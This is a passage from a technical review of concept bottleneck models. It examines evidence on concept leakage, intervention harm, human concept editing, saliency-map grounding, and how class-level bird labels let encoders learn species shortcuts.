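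Intervention curves are therefore weaker evidence about leakage than they are often taken to be. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), models trained with a penalty on excess information become steadily more accurate as the researchers correct more groups of concepts. The paper presents this steady rise as a demonstration that leakage is minimal. The rise is a real advantage for a user, and the penalty may well reduce leakage, but the curve alone can't establish that it did. The same experiments also show a drawback of hard concepts. Models that pass on only yes/no values reached high accuracy after many corrections, but they started far lower and improved slowly over the first few.

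Entering false values makes the test more demanding. If a model's predictions bypass the concepts, they should change little whether a person enters true or false values. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) compares a concept embedding model with a variant called LDCBM on the bird data. The embedding model gained less from true values and also lost less when every value was false. The smaller gain alone might only mean that the model had little room to improve, but together with the smaller loss it suggests that the model's predictions depend less on the concepts.

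### Stopping after a few corrections

Most of these tests correct every concept, but a person is unlikely to correct dozens of concepts. The early corrections matter most and can raise accuracy substantially. In the robot benchmark of *Measuring What Matters*, a bottleneck model identified 83.9% of robots without help, 95.2% after at most one perfect correction per robot, and 97.3% after perfect correction of every concept. Accuracy after a single correction was lower when the correction came from a simulated expert who makes mistakes (89.8%) or from a language model (84.7%). The accuracy of ECBM, which predicts from the image instead of its concepts, fell from 86.9% to 83.4% after a single perfect correction.

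Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, study what happens between the first correction and the last. For a set $S$ of corrected concepts, let $\mathcal R_S$ be the model's average target loss after the correction and $\mathcal R_\varnothing$ its loss before. The intervention harm is

$$\eta(S)=\mathcal R_S-\mathcal R_\varnothing,$$

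and correcting $S$ is harmful if this is above zero. They call it endpoint harm when $S$ contains every concept and partial harm when some remain uncorrected. The measure is the intervenability of Marcinkevičs and colleagues with its sign reversed, calculated for one chosen set of concepts.

Verghese and colleagues mainly dispute Espinosa Zarlenga's argument that leakage is benign under two conditions. For a hybrid model, the first condition is that the extra units hold the information about the target that the concepts lack, and the second is that the information belonging to a concept stays in that concept's own score. Verghese and colleagues prove that correcting a concept can increase the loss by any amount, however closely the model meets the first condition and even if it meets the second exactly.

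The proof uses a model that stores a missing fact in a form that depends on the predicted concept. Suppose the target is 1 point if a listed concept is present, plus 10 if an unlisted factor is present. An extra unit records only whether the factor agrees with the predicted concept, so the label predictor has to combine the two to work out the factor. Suppose both are present, making the target 11, but the encoder wrongly marks the concept as absent. The extra unit then records "disagree", so the label predictor correctly infers that the factor is present and predicts 10, an error of 1. When a person corrects the concept to "present", the extra unit still records "disagree", so the label predictor wrongly infers that the factor is absent and predicts 1, which raises the error to 10.

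In this example, every correction of a real mistake makes the prediction worse. But "any amount" of harm depends on the units of the target. The proof increases the harm by giving the unlisted factor more weight in the target, which also increases the target's variance. If the encoder gets the concept wrong with probability $p$, the harm in this construction stays below $4p$ times that variance. A model that nearly meets the first condition must have a small $p$ here, so its average harm is small relative to the target's variance. The theorem shows that the conditions don't guarantee safe corrections, but not how often training produces a code like this.

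Verghese and colleagues used artificial data to test all 120 orders in which a person might correct five listed concepts. For models without special training, 84% of the orders at some point left predictions worse than they were with no correction. This share rose as unlisted concepts gained influence over the target.

They then used the image-level labels to draw up 80 sets of 50 bird concepts, and trained hybrid models with 32 extra units on each set. There are too many combinations of 50 corrections to check them all, so they sampled 512 random orders. In models without special training, correcting all 50 concepts increased the loss by 0.0198 on average. When they added a training loss on fully corrected concepts, correcting all 50 reduced the loss slightly, by 0.0019. But in 91.2% of the correction orders, the corrections still increased the loss at some point before all 50 were made.

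Their remedy is to train on the steps between. The monotonic loss compares the target loss $\ell$ before and after one more correction, and penalises only increases:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{mono}}=\mathbb E\big[\max(\ell_{S\cup\{i\}}-\ell_S,\;0)\big].$$

During training, they draw at random how many concepts have already been corrected, then which ones, and then the next concept $i$. The penalty adjusts the extra units and the label predictor but not the concept scores, because the model might otherwise reduce the penalty by predicting the concepts less faithfully. With this loss added, the share of orders with a harmful state fell from 91.2% to 51.4%. Accuracy before correction was about 78% with or without the special losses.

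These percentages make the average harm seem larger than it is. An order counts as harmful if the average loss at any intermediate state exceeds its starting value by more than 0.00000001. In the sampled orders, the largest average harm at any state was 0.0054 in models trained only on full correction, and 0.0004 with the monotonic loss. Loss here is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right species, so a harm of 0.0054 would lower a probability of 0.700 to about 0.696. However, averages over all the test images can hide greater harm on some birds if predictions for others improve.

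The benefit of correction is just as small. After training on fully corrected concepts, entering the true values of all 50 concepts would raise a probability of 0.700 only to about 0.701. These models seem to rely mostly on their extra units and hardly use the concepts. The monotonic loss would not penalize a label predictor that ignored its concepts completely, so low harm from corrections is useful only if they still do some good.

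### What people do with the controls

All these experiments simulate the person making corrections. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) let real people make the corrections. Across two studies, they analysed results from 705 participants recruited online. In one, people judged whether emails were fraudulent, a familiar task with rather vague concepts such as "time pressure". In the other, they told apart two species of sparrow, an unfamiliar task with concepts that are easier to see, such as a striped chest.

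Each participant classified ten items in one of four conditions: without help, with the model's predicted label, with the label and six predicted concepts, or with concepts they could also switch on and off to see a new prediction. The model was right about eight of the ten items. Its two halves were trained independently, the method Margeloiu and colleagues consider most promising.

| Help from the model | Emails judged correctly | Sparrows judged correctly |
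|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Label | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

For the emails, all three kinds of help beat no help, with no significant difference between them. For the sparrows, only the two conditions with concepts did significantly better than no help, and neither was significantly better than the label alone. Letting people edit the concepts, rather than only see them, added at most one point. The concepts clearly helped when the model was wrong about an email. People who saw fixed concepts were then right in 68% of their judgments, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label.

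About a third of the people who could edit the concepts never did so. The others were more likely to change a concept the model had got wrong than one it had got right. In the sparrow study, participants changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the right ones. For the emails, the figures were 22% and 9%. Because the model gets most concepts right, even a low rate of unnecessary changes can produce many of them. If each recorded intervention changed a different value, these rates imply that nearly two thirds of the changes to email concepts overwrote a value that agreed with the annotation, compared with about a fifth for the sparrows.

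That would fit the difference in results. Participants judged sparrows correctly 88% of the time when they had edited a concept and 79% when they had not, but for emails the difference was not significant (82% and 83%). Excluding participants who never edited anything raises accuracy with editable sparrow concepts to 86%, just significantly better than with the label alone ($p=0.049$). This comparison is weaker than the others because people who choose to edit concepts may also be more careful. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this but doubt that it fully explains the result, since excluding participants who never edited made no difference in the email study.

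Using the controls may also have made people more sceptical. Overall trust in the model didn't differ between conditions. But on one of eight questions, participants in both studies who edited concepts were less inclined than those who saw only the label to agree that the system could outperform a novice.

Another weakness of the sparrow study is that Bogani and colleagues excluded 38% of participants, mostly for failing attention checks, and disproportionately from the group without help. To fill the gaps, they assigned later recruits to particular conditions instead of at random, although the results were the same for the first 400 people, whom they had assigned randomly. They also chose photographs in which every concept was visible and checked the labels by hand, which made the task easier than it would have been with the standard bird data.

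## Do concept scores respond to the right part of the image?

A concept score is grounded if it responds to the part of the image that shows the concept. A person who corrects the concept "striped chest" looks at the sparrow's chest and assumes that the model's score came from there too. In the second half of their critique, Margeloiu and colleagues found that both joint and independent models lacked grounding.

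Three methods produced saliency maps that trace each concept score back to the pixels. The simplest takes the gradient of the score, which measures how strongly a tiny change in each pixel would change the score. SmoothGrad averages that gradient over several noisy copies of the image. Integrated Gradients, also used on the label predictor, is applied here to pixels instead of concept scores. The "wing pattern" map that covered the whole bird is an average of the maps for solid, spotted and striped wings. None of the three methods highlighted the leg for "leg colour", and the maps for "bill shape" also mostly highlighted areas outside the bill.

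This evidence consists of a few training photographs for which both models had predicted the concepts correctly. It covers three of the 28 groups of bird concepts, and the researchers didn't measure how much of each saliency map fell on the right part. That is a narrow basis for their conclusion about learned concepts in general. They also suspect that existing saliency methods may be poorly suited to bottleneck models. If so, the problem could be with the maps.

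### How far to trust a saliency map

A saliency map can look convincing without showing what a network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested for this by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. If a map reflects what the network learned, it should change as the learned weights are replaced. Maps from plain gradients did change, as did those from Grad-CAM, which finds the regions of a late layer that matter most for an output. Maps from Guided Grad-CAM, a sharper variant, barely changed after the higher layers were randomized. Integrated Gradients maps still showed the outline of a photographed bird after several blocks of layers were randomized.

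That last result weakens the evidence on wing pattern. Margeloiu and colleagues made their main maps for it with Integrated Gradients, which can produce a map of the whole bird even from a partly random network. The method multiplies each pixel's gradient by that pixel's difference from the baseline, so the bird's shape can appear in the map. The leg-colour maps are harder to explain this way, since the leg is also part of the bird's outline and plain gradients missed it too. But all three methods rely on the same gradients, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2019) also showed that tiny changes to an image can greatly alter its saliency map without changing the prediction.

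A wide map can also be legitimate. Finding the wing requires detecting where the bird is and which way it faces, so pixels elsewhere on the body can properly affect the score.

### An accurate score from the wrong pixels

A model can meet all three goals without grounding its concepts in the right part of the image. Suppose that yellow legs and a yellow bill always occur together in the data, and that the encoder predicts "yellow legs" from the bill. The score is always correct and contains no information beyond the true concept, so there is no leakage. The label predictor can depend on the score alone and give it the appropriate weight. Replacing the score with the true value does no harm because the two are equal.

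If the correlation weakens, so that legs and bill match in only 60% of the birds in a new region, the score's accuracy drops from 100% to 60%. Koh and colleagues' test with misleading backgrounds wouldn't reveal this weakness, because it changed the backgrounds but not the birds.

Correcting a concept can also turn a right prediction into a wrong one. Suppose the species depends on the bill, which isn't among the listed concepts, and the label predictor has learned to use "yellow legs" instead. For a bird with a yellow bill and grey legs, the encoder wrongly marks "yellow legs" as present, and the model predicts the right species. If a person then correctly marks the concept as absent, the model switches to the wrong species.

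Independent training, which Margeloiu and colleagues recommend, doesn't prevent any of this. In the example, the label predictor could have learned from true concept values, because these matched the bill in training. The encoder learns only whether a concept is present, however the two halves are trained. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) also notes that no training signal ties a concept to a specific area of the image.

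Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, compared the training methods directly. They generated images of squares and triangles in which each concept depends on one object and the objects vary independently. For each concept $j$, they searched for the edit outside that object's region that changes the score most, and averaged over the $k$ concepts:

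$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\max_{x'}\big|g_j(x')-g_j(x)\big|,$$

where $x'$ must equal $x$ inside the region of concept $j$. On images with two objects, a joint and an independent encoder with seven layers both predicted the concepts perfectly, and both got the worst possible value, 1.00. An edit to the rest of the image could push a score from one extreme to the other.

Raman and colleagues call this quantity "locality leakage", but it differs from leakage in the sense of unwanted extra information in concept scores. Locality leakage varied widely between networks with three and seven layers, while two existing measures of the unwanted information barely changed and showed almost none.

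The measure is very demanding because the search can make edits of any size and resembles an adversarial attack, which can fool most neural networks. It shows that pixels elsewhere can change a score, but not that they do so in ordinary photographs.

### Covering the named part

A more natural test is to hide part of the image and see which scores change. In the bird photographs, Raman and colleagues covered one body part at a time with a black circle, but left uncovered any pixels closer to the centre of another part. In photographs of everyday scenes from the COCO dataset, they blacked out the box around an object such as a fork. The table gives the average change in concept score, on a scale from 0 to 1, for jointly trained models.

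| Dataset | Relevant region covered | Irrelevant region covered |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| COCO | 0.144 | 0.095 |

Even an ideal encoder's scores would change little on average when the relevant part of a bird is covered, so the change of 0.113 is less surprising than Raman and colleagues suggest. Suppose each concept is present in 10% of images, about the average for this dataset, and an ideal encoder gives a score of 0.1 when it can't see the part. Covering the part then lowers the score by 0.9 in the 10% of images with the concept and raises it by 0.1 in the other 90%, an average change of 0.18.

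The 0.107 change is more worrying, since covering an irrelevant part should ideally change nothing. Some of it may come from the black circle, which is unlike anything in the training data. Neighbouring parts such as the throat and breast also have no sharp border, so a circle over one may hide some of the other. Filling the circle with the dataset's average colour instead of black reduced the changes, but the pattern was the same.

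Two individual cases avoid the problem with averages. In one bird photograph, Raman and colleagues covered the entire tail, and the encoder still predicted the tail's colour with high confidence. In *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Huang, Song and colleagues (2024) removed a bird's head from a photograph, and the predicted probability of a grey forehead fell only from 86.4% to 82.7%.

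It's debatable whether this is a mistake. A birdwatcher who can't see the tail may also infer its colour from the chest. Raman and colleagues accept the use of relevant context, and note that the encoder must still predict concepts for parts that are hidden in some training photographs. But a user who reads "grey forehead" will probably take it as an observation, when the score may only estimate what similar birds usually have.

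### Where the maps point, measured

Huang and colleagues also scored saliency maps for far more than a few selected photographs. The bird dataset includes the positions of 15 body parts. For each concept present in an image, they drew a 90-by-90-pixel box around the strongest point on its map and checked whether the box contained the right part. They cropped every photograph to the bird and repeated the test with eight image networks, five convolutional and three transformer-based.

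| Model | Convolutional networks | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck model | 18.9–26.2% | 11.7–13.7% |
| Hard concepts | 20.6–28.1% | 10.4–15.8% |
| Label-free | 28.1–32.3% | 12.0–18.4% |
| Post-hoc | 34.1–46.4% | 10.7–16.2% |
| Huang and colleagues' model | 62.8–70.5% | 42.4–47.2% |

If the images were 224 pixels on each side, a common size for these networks, the box would cover 16% of the image. The ordinary model would then do little better than a randomly placed box, and slightly worse than one when it uses a transformer. Hard concepts limit leakage but barely improve these results, which makes sense if an encoder can produce a definite yes or no from the wrong pixels.

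Huang and colleagues blame the averaging of features over the whole image, which most encoders do before predicting concepts. Their model instead compares each region with learned examples of bird parts, called prototypes, and predicts concepts from the best matches. Extra training losses keep the model's internal regions aligned with the image and make concepts about the same part rely on the same place. Training uses no part positions, and the model identifies species at least as accurately as the ordinary model with every network tested.

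The comparison somewhat favours Huang and colleagues' model, because its maps come from its own prototypes, while those for the older designs come from Grad-CAM++, a relative of Grad-CAM. A low score for an older model could reflect a poor map. Huang and colleagues also blacked out the relevant parts, a check that doesn't use maps. Concept accuracy fell much further in their full model than in a version without the extra losses, so those losses made the concepts depend more on the right regions.

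Newer models that don't use human concept labels have the same difficulty. In *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model*, Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested two of them, Label-free CBM and VLG-CBM, along with their own model, LCBM. LCBM learns a prototype for each concept with guidance from a vision-language model. On the bird images, they measured how often a concept's highlighted area contained the right part, and how much of the concept's score remained after they blacked out that part. They also asked GPT-4o whether the concepts that contributed most to each prediction were in the picture.

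| Model | Top concepts present in the image | Highlighted area contains the part | Score left after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-free CBM | 44.7% | 65.3% | 87.2% |
| VLG-CBM | 68.2% | 53.8% | 90.4% |
| LCBM | 76.6% | 72.4% | 79.3% |

VLG-CBM learns from boxes drawn by an object detector, and the concepts it relies on are present in the image more often than those Label-free CBM relies on. Yet its scores depend less on the right part of the image than Label-free CBM's do. Checking whether the named concepts are present therefore doesn't show which part of the image the scores depend on.

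The deletion figures imply that the average concept score was between 0.85 and 0.90 before deletion. At a score of 0.5, a little under 60% of that, the model is undecided about whether the concept is present. Deleting the part moves the average score about a fifth of the way to 0.5 in VLG-CBM, a third in Label-free CBM and half in LCBM. Even in LCBM, much of the evidence for a concept seems to come from elsewhere.

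Location scores from different studies aren't comparable. The label-free design scores 65.3% in Jeon and colleagues' test but at most 32.3% in Huang and colleagues' test, which also uses birds. Jeon and colleagues accept any highlighted area that contains the part, however large, while Huang and colleagues use a box of fixed size. A ranking of models within one study is more informative than the share of concepts reported as grounded.

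### When concepts stop appearing together

Raman and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why an encoder can be accurate without looking at the right place. Suppose it already knows some concepts perfectly, and $s$ facts about them, such as "the chest is white", each predict a further concept with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Each fact holds in at least a share $\beta$ of images. According to the theorem, some predictor can get the further concept from the known ones alone with an error of at most

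$$\alpha+(1-\beta)^s.$$

With ten facts, $\alpha=0.05$ and $\beta=0.3$, the error would be at most 8%.

However, the theorem's conditions are too weak to guarantee this bound, because they allow the ten facts to be copies of one another. Suppose the same fact, listed ten times, holds in half the images and determines whether the concept is present there, while in the other half the concept is present or absent at random. The formula gives an error of 0.1%, but no predictor using those facts can do better than 25%. The proof multiplies probabilities as though the facts were independent, but the theorem doesn't require independence. The broader point holds without the bound, since a single concept that always accompanies another is enough to predict it.

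If correlation is the cause, more varied training data should help. Raman and colleagues tested this with generated images of four objects, varying how many of the possible concept combinations appeared in the training data. The score for one object kept responding to changes in the others until the training data included about 75% of the combinations. The class-level bird labels contain at most 200 combinations of 112 concepts, one for each species.

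Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024) use this to reply to the 2021 critique in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* They argue that ordinary bottleneck models can learn the right regions if the labels are accurate and the concepts don't always occur together. To test this, they generated pictures of three playing cards on varied backgrounds. The concepts are the individual cards and the target is the type of poker hand, such as a pair or a flush.

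They made three versions of the dataset, each with 10,000 images. One draws the cards at random from all 52, and another balances the types of hand, which makes some cards appear together more often. The third imitates the bird labels by using the same three cards for every example of a given type of hand, with only 11 different cards. To locate the source of each concept score, they used layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the score backwards through the network and divides it among the pixels as positive or negative relevance. They calculated what share of the relevance on the three cards fell on the right one. An even spread would put a third on each.

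In the first two versions, most concepts had 70–80% of their positive relevance on the right card, and most had only 10–30% of their negative relevance there. For an ordinary network trained without concept labels, both figures were about 30–40%, so the method is unlikely to be just tracing the cards regardless of what the network has learned. The concept models' encoders learned only from concept labels, so the same training that failed on the birds can produce scores that respond to the right part of the image when the data is suitable.

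With fixed hands, most concepts had little relevance on the right card, even though concept accuracy was at least 99.98%. The two and four of hearts, for example, appeared only in the straight flush and always together, so an encoder could get both concepts right by recognising either card. Concept accuracy can't detect this shortcut, because the test images contain the same pairings.

But co-occurrence of this kind doesn't explain every failure. Only four of the 11 cards have a partner that appears in exactly the same hands. The labels distinguish each of the other seven from every other card, yet Furby and colleagues found clear grounding for only two of them, the four of clubs and the four of spades. An encoder can also recognise the whole hand from any of its cards and then output the three concepts that go with it. To rule that out, a dataset needs concepts that vary within each target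 class, as they do in the other two versions.

Support from real images was weaker. Furby and colleagues trained models on CheXpert, which contains 224,316 chest x-rays, using 13 findings as concepts. A program had extracted the training labels from radiologists' reports, so some were probably wrong. They compared the saliency maps with regions that two radiologists had outlined. Even the best-located concept had just under 40% of its positive relevance inside the outline. This can't be compared with the 70–80% for the cards, because it is a share of the positive relevance in the whole image, and they don't report how much would fall inside each outline if the relevance were spread evenly.

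When Furby and colleagues kept only x-rays that shared a single combination of findings, the maps for different concepts became almost identical. The models trained on varied findings produced distinct maps, but they did better on some concepts, such as consolidation, and worse on others, such as lung opacity. Furby and colleagues explain that a model that uses one region for every concept will score well on any concept that belongs there. They made these x-ray maps with Guided Grad-CAM, which had failed the randomisation check, so their results on the cards are much stronger evidence.

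## How much of the failure comes from the labels of the bird benchmark?

The playing cards with fixed hands imitate the standard bird labels, which give every photograph of a species the same 112 concept values. Much of the evidence against grounding comes from models trained on those labels, as does Margeloiu and colleagues' evidence about concept importance. Some of these failures may come from the labels rather than the bottleneck design. Saralajew and colleagues examined this in their audit of the bird dataset by comparing the class-level labels with the original image-level ones, which record what one crowdworker marked in each photograph, and training models on both.

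### Where the two sets of labels disagree

The two sets agree on about 82% of image-concept pairs. Saralajew and colleagues trace the disagreement to three sources. The first is hidden parts, because a class-level label includes a bird's leg colour even when the photograph doesn't show its legs. The second is the majority vote, which removes differences within a species, such as those between males and females. Most photographs of black terns show black underparts and a few show white ones, but the vote labels them all black. The third is crowdworker error. For one photograph that shows only a bird's head, the worker marked concepts for the body and tail. Some concepts are also a matter of opinion, so Bogani and colleagues left a bird's main colour out of their sparrow study.

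The workers had rated how certain they were of each mark. Keeping only the most certain marks, about 55% of the pairs, raised agreement to just 84%. In almost two thirds of the disagreements, the worker had marked a concept as present when it was absent in the class-level label. Hidden parts should usually cause the opposite disagreement, so they probably explain no more than about a third of the disagreements.

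Agreement of 82% is less impressive than it looks, because most concepts are absent from most birds and two sets of labels can easily agree on absences. *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) checked 17 concepts in photographs whose class-level label was "present" and found that the worker had marked the concept in only 57.5% of cases.

Saralajew and colleagues argue that an encoder that judged each photograph only by what it shows would match the class-level labels just 82% of the time. On this view, the 95% that published models reach must come partly from recognising the species. The argument is too strict because it treats the workers' marks as the truth. The majority vote may well correct one worker's mistake, and a careful observer would then agree with the class-level label. In the audit, joint and embedding models trained on the workers' marks matched the class-level labels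 on 84% of pairs but the workers' marks on only 80%. They may have averaged out the workers' errors, or they may have learned what is typical of each species. The argument still holds for hidden parts, since a photograph without visible legs can't show their colour.

### Looking the concepts up

With class-level labels, an encoder can get every concept right by recognising the species and outputting the list of concepts that goes with it. As with the playing cards, the usual accuracy test can't detect this.

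To test bottleneck models, Bader and colleagues used an image generator to make 38,400 realistic pictures of birds from 33 species, changing one feature in each, such as giving a blue jay a yellow crown. People identified the changed feature correctly 94% of the time. In one example, a bottleneck model predicted exactly the same concepts for the altered blue jay as for an ordinary one, including a blue crown.

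| Training | Labels | New feature detected | Old feature marked absent | Concept accuracy on real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Class-level | 40.8% | 51.6% | 96.7% |
| Joint | Class-level | 34.3% | 54.0% | 96.9% |
| Independent | Image-level | 32.8% | 73.6% | 85.3% |
| Joint | Image-level | 27.1% | 67.1% | 86.0% |

The models trained on class-level labels still predicted the old feature in nearly half the pictures. Models trained on image-level labels made this error less often, but they also detected the new feature less often, so they may just have been more likely to predict "absent" in general. Another model in the test detected the new feature in 0.39% of pictures and never predicted the old one, yet its concept accuracy on real photographs was 79.4%.

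Averaging the first two percentage columns cancels out a general preference for "absent". A model that ignored the changed feature and was equally likely to report the old and the new one would get 50%. The independent model gets 46% with class-level labels and 53% with image-level ones, and the joint model gets 44% and 47%. Better labels seem to help a little, but these encoders still don't base their predictions on the crown. A concept embedding model gets 66%. The generated pictures differ from the training photographs in other ways, which may account for some of the errors.

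Concept labels can reveal the class in other datasets too. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) examines VLG-CBM, whose standard training labels a concept as present only on images of certain classes. With random words as concepts, the model was nearly as accurate as an ordinary network while using only one or two concepts per prediction. Labelling every concept across all images substantially reduced accuracy for both random words and real concepts.

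Class-level labels also make corrections look more useful, because someone who enters all 112 class-level values has in effect entered the name of the species. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, found that correcting every concept reduced the error to 0% on birds, but only to about 29% on a set of skin-disease images. A person who correctly enters that a black tern has white underparts can turn a right answer into a wrong one, because the label predictor has learned that black terns have black underparts. Koh and colleagues acknowledged that their bird results were optimistic because they assumed that all birds of a species share the same concepts.

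Setting hidden concepts to zero, as Koh and colleagues describe in their appendix, causes a separate problem. Shin and colleagues tried it on images where the model had already predicted every concept correctly. The corrections should have changed nothing, but the species error rose to more than seven times its starting value.

### How much the concepts reveal about the species

Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers on the true image-level concepts to test how well the concepts alone identify a bird. The best, a small neural network, identified the species correctly 37.5% of the time, while published bottleneck models reach 70% or more. With class-level values, a classifier can solve the same task perfectly by lookup. The 112 concepts are therefore complete with class-level labels but very incomplete with image-level ones.

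The 37.5% is a reference point that a model can exceed, since the labels are noisy and an encoder can pick up finer evidence than they record. The training set also has only about 24 photographs per species, so a classifier with more examples might do better. An accuracy of 70% therefore doesn't prove that a model ignores its concepts, but it does need an explanation.

Saralajew and colleagues used probes to check whether a finished model uses information that its concept scores don't contain. They trained a new linear classifier, the probe, to predict the species from those scores alone, and compared its accuracy with the model's own. If the model is much more accurate than the probe, it may be using such information. They also trained probes on the yes/no values.

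| Model | Labels | Model's own accuracy | Probe on scores | Gap (points) | Probe on yes/no values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | Class-level | 72.6% | 69.0% | 3.6 | 68.5% |
| Joint | Image-level | 58.2% | 57.2% | 1.0 | 52.1% |
| Embedding | Class-level | 76.9% | 69.7% | 7.2 | 69.5% |
| Embedding | Image-level | 67.5% | 52.2% | 15.3 | 38.8% |

The embedding model has the larger gap with both kinds of label. A probe on the vectors that its label predictor receives recovered nearly all of the model's accuracy with class-level labels (75.0%) and all of it with image-level labels (68.6%). So the probes on the scores were probably not just poor classifiers, and the information missing from the scores is in the vectors.

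Saralajew and colleagues warn against reading the joint model's gap in the same way. Its label predictor was trained together with the encoder, while the probe was trained afterwards, which could account for part of the gap. They still suggest that some of it comes from information that bypasses the concepts. But the label predictor in an ordinary bottleneck model receives only the concept scores, so the gap must come from differences in how the probe and the label predictor use those scores.

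For the joint model, the probe's own accuracy is more informative. With image-level labels it is 57.2%, about 20 points above the reference, even though no class-level labels were involved. Better measurement of the concepts probably doesn't explain this gap, because the joint model's scores predicted the image-level concepts with an average AUC of only 0.64, where guessing gives 0.5. A more restricted model in the same audit predicted the concepts better, with an AUC of 0.70, but a probe on its scores identified species with only 25.2% accuracy.

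With class-level labels, thresholding the scores lowers the probes' accuracy by less than a point, because the pattern of yes/no values is enough to identify most species. Hard concepts therefore don't keep information about the species out of the bottleneck on this benchmark.

### From the whole bird to a small patch

The restricted model is the end point of a series of experiments on how information about the species gets into concept scores. Saralajew and colleagues varied how much of the image each internal feature can depend on. A standard ResNet50 combines information from most or all of the image, while a BagNet computes each feature from one small square patch. In both cases, the score for concept $j$ is its best match anywhere in the image,

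$$s_j(x)=\max_{u,v}\ \cos\big(z_j(u,v),\,p_j\big),$$

where $z_j(u,v)$ is the feature vector for that concept at position $(u,v)$ and $p_j$ is a learned vector representing the concept. They trained the encoders on class-level concepts, without the species except in the last row of the table, and then measured how well a linear probe could name the species from the scores.

| Area behind each feature | Training | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy of probe |
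|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | Concepts only | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | Concepts only | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | Concepts only | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | Concepts only | 76.2% | 15.9% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | Concepts and species | 70.6% | 55.0% |

Going from the whole image to 33-pixel patches lowers concept accuracy by about 5 points and the species probe's accuracy by 29. Most of the species information in the whole-image scores therefore seems to come from context beyond a small patch. But some of the lost information may be legitimate, because a small patch can't show the shape of a wing. Changing the network may also alter more than the patch size, so Saralajew and colleagues don't treat the sweep as an exact breakdown of causes.

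They point out that the 43% for 33-pixel patches is close to the 37.5% that true concepts support. The match may be partly a coincidence, because the 43% comes from class-level labels and the 37.5% from image-level ones. With image-level labels, the same restricted model falls to 25%, well below 37.5%.

Adding species training to the 33-pixel model raised the probe's accuracy from 43% to 55% and lowered concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%. This is the clearest sign in the audit that training on the target can move scores away from their concepts. Koh and colleagues saw no such drop in their joint bird model. The class-level labels may explain the difference, because an encoder that processes the whole bird can reduce both losses by recognising the species. This is harder for an encoder limited to patches, so the two losses can push its scores in different directions.

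The effects of two other design choices are less clear. When all concepts shared one set of features instead of having their own, the probe's accuracy fell from 72% to 65% for whole images and from 43% to 21% for 33-pixel patches, but concept accuracy also fell. In a separate experiment on an ordinary bottleneck model, Saralajew and colleagues fixed the length of the feature and concept vectors, so that only their directions could affect a score. Species accuracy fell from 39.8% to 3.4%, while concept accuracy barely changed. They conclude that the lengths had carried information about the species. There may be a simpler explanation for part of the drop. As they explain elsewhere, a single shared vector of fixed length can't point towards many different concepts at once.

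### The head as a stand-in for the rest of the bird

Small patches make grounding easier to check, because the patch with the highest match produces the score and can be located without a saliency map. Saralajew and colleagues measured how often that patch was centred within about 34 pixels of the right body part, in images 224 pixels wide. They counted only concepts that were present and correctly predicted, and only when the body part was visible.

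| Body part | Class-level labels | Image-level labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

With class-level labels, the encoder often predicts body, wing and tail concepts from the head. The head is very useful for telling species apart, and the species determines every class-level label. Image-level labels weaken this shortcut because the label for a tail concept can differ between photographs of the same species.

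Even so, image-level labels don't solve the problem. A circle with a radius of 34 pixels covers about 7% of the image, so the results for tails and legs are no better than a randomly chosen patch would give. In a stricter test, Saralajew and colleagues took pairs of concepts, such as the same colour on two different parts, and checked whether the patch was closer to the right part than to the other. It was closer to the right part 52% of the time with class-level labels and 57% with image-level labels, where chance is 50%.

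They also blurred the part a concept refers to and compared the drop in that concept's score with the drop from blurring a random area or an unrelated part. They ran this test only on models trained with class-level labels.

| Model | Fall in score | Extra fall compared with random area | Extra fall compared with unrelated part | Species prediction changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted, 33-pixel patches | 0.437 | 0.355 | 0.153 | 29.1% |
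| Concept embedding model | 0.034 | 0.017 | 0.003 | 19.4% |

Saralajew and colleagues warn against directly comparing how far the two models' scores fell. The restricted model's scores run from −1 to 1 and the embedding model's from 0 to 1, and the models also differ in their networks, image preparation and the cases tested. Probabilities near 1 are especially hard to move. Lowering the logit by 1 takes a probability of 0.5 down to 0.27, but takes 0.99 only to 0.97. Comparing scores within each model is safer. The embedding model's scores fell almost as much when the researchers blurred an unrelated part as when they blurred the right one. Its species prediction changed in about a fifth of cases, so a person watching the concept probabilities would see little sign of why.

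The restricted model's scores respond to local evidence, but that evidence is often on the head. For head concepts, blurring the head lowered the score by 0.755 and changed the species prediction 49.4% of the time. For concepts elsewhere on the bird, blurring the part the concept describes lowered the score by 0.135 and changed the prediction 13.9% of the time.

### Which parts of the 2021 critique depend on the labels

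The labels could explain the saliency maps more easily than the rest of Margeloiu and colleagues' evidence. If the head identifies the species, an encoder trained on class-level labels can predict wing pattern without using the wing. It would learn the same shortcut in joint and independent training, which fits their finding that both fail. But the failure on their other example, leg colour, might well have persisted with better labels, since even image-level training placed only 4% of leg concepts on the leg.

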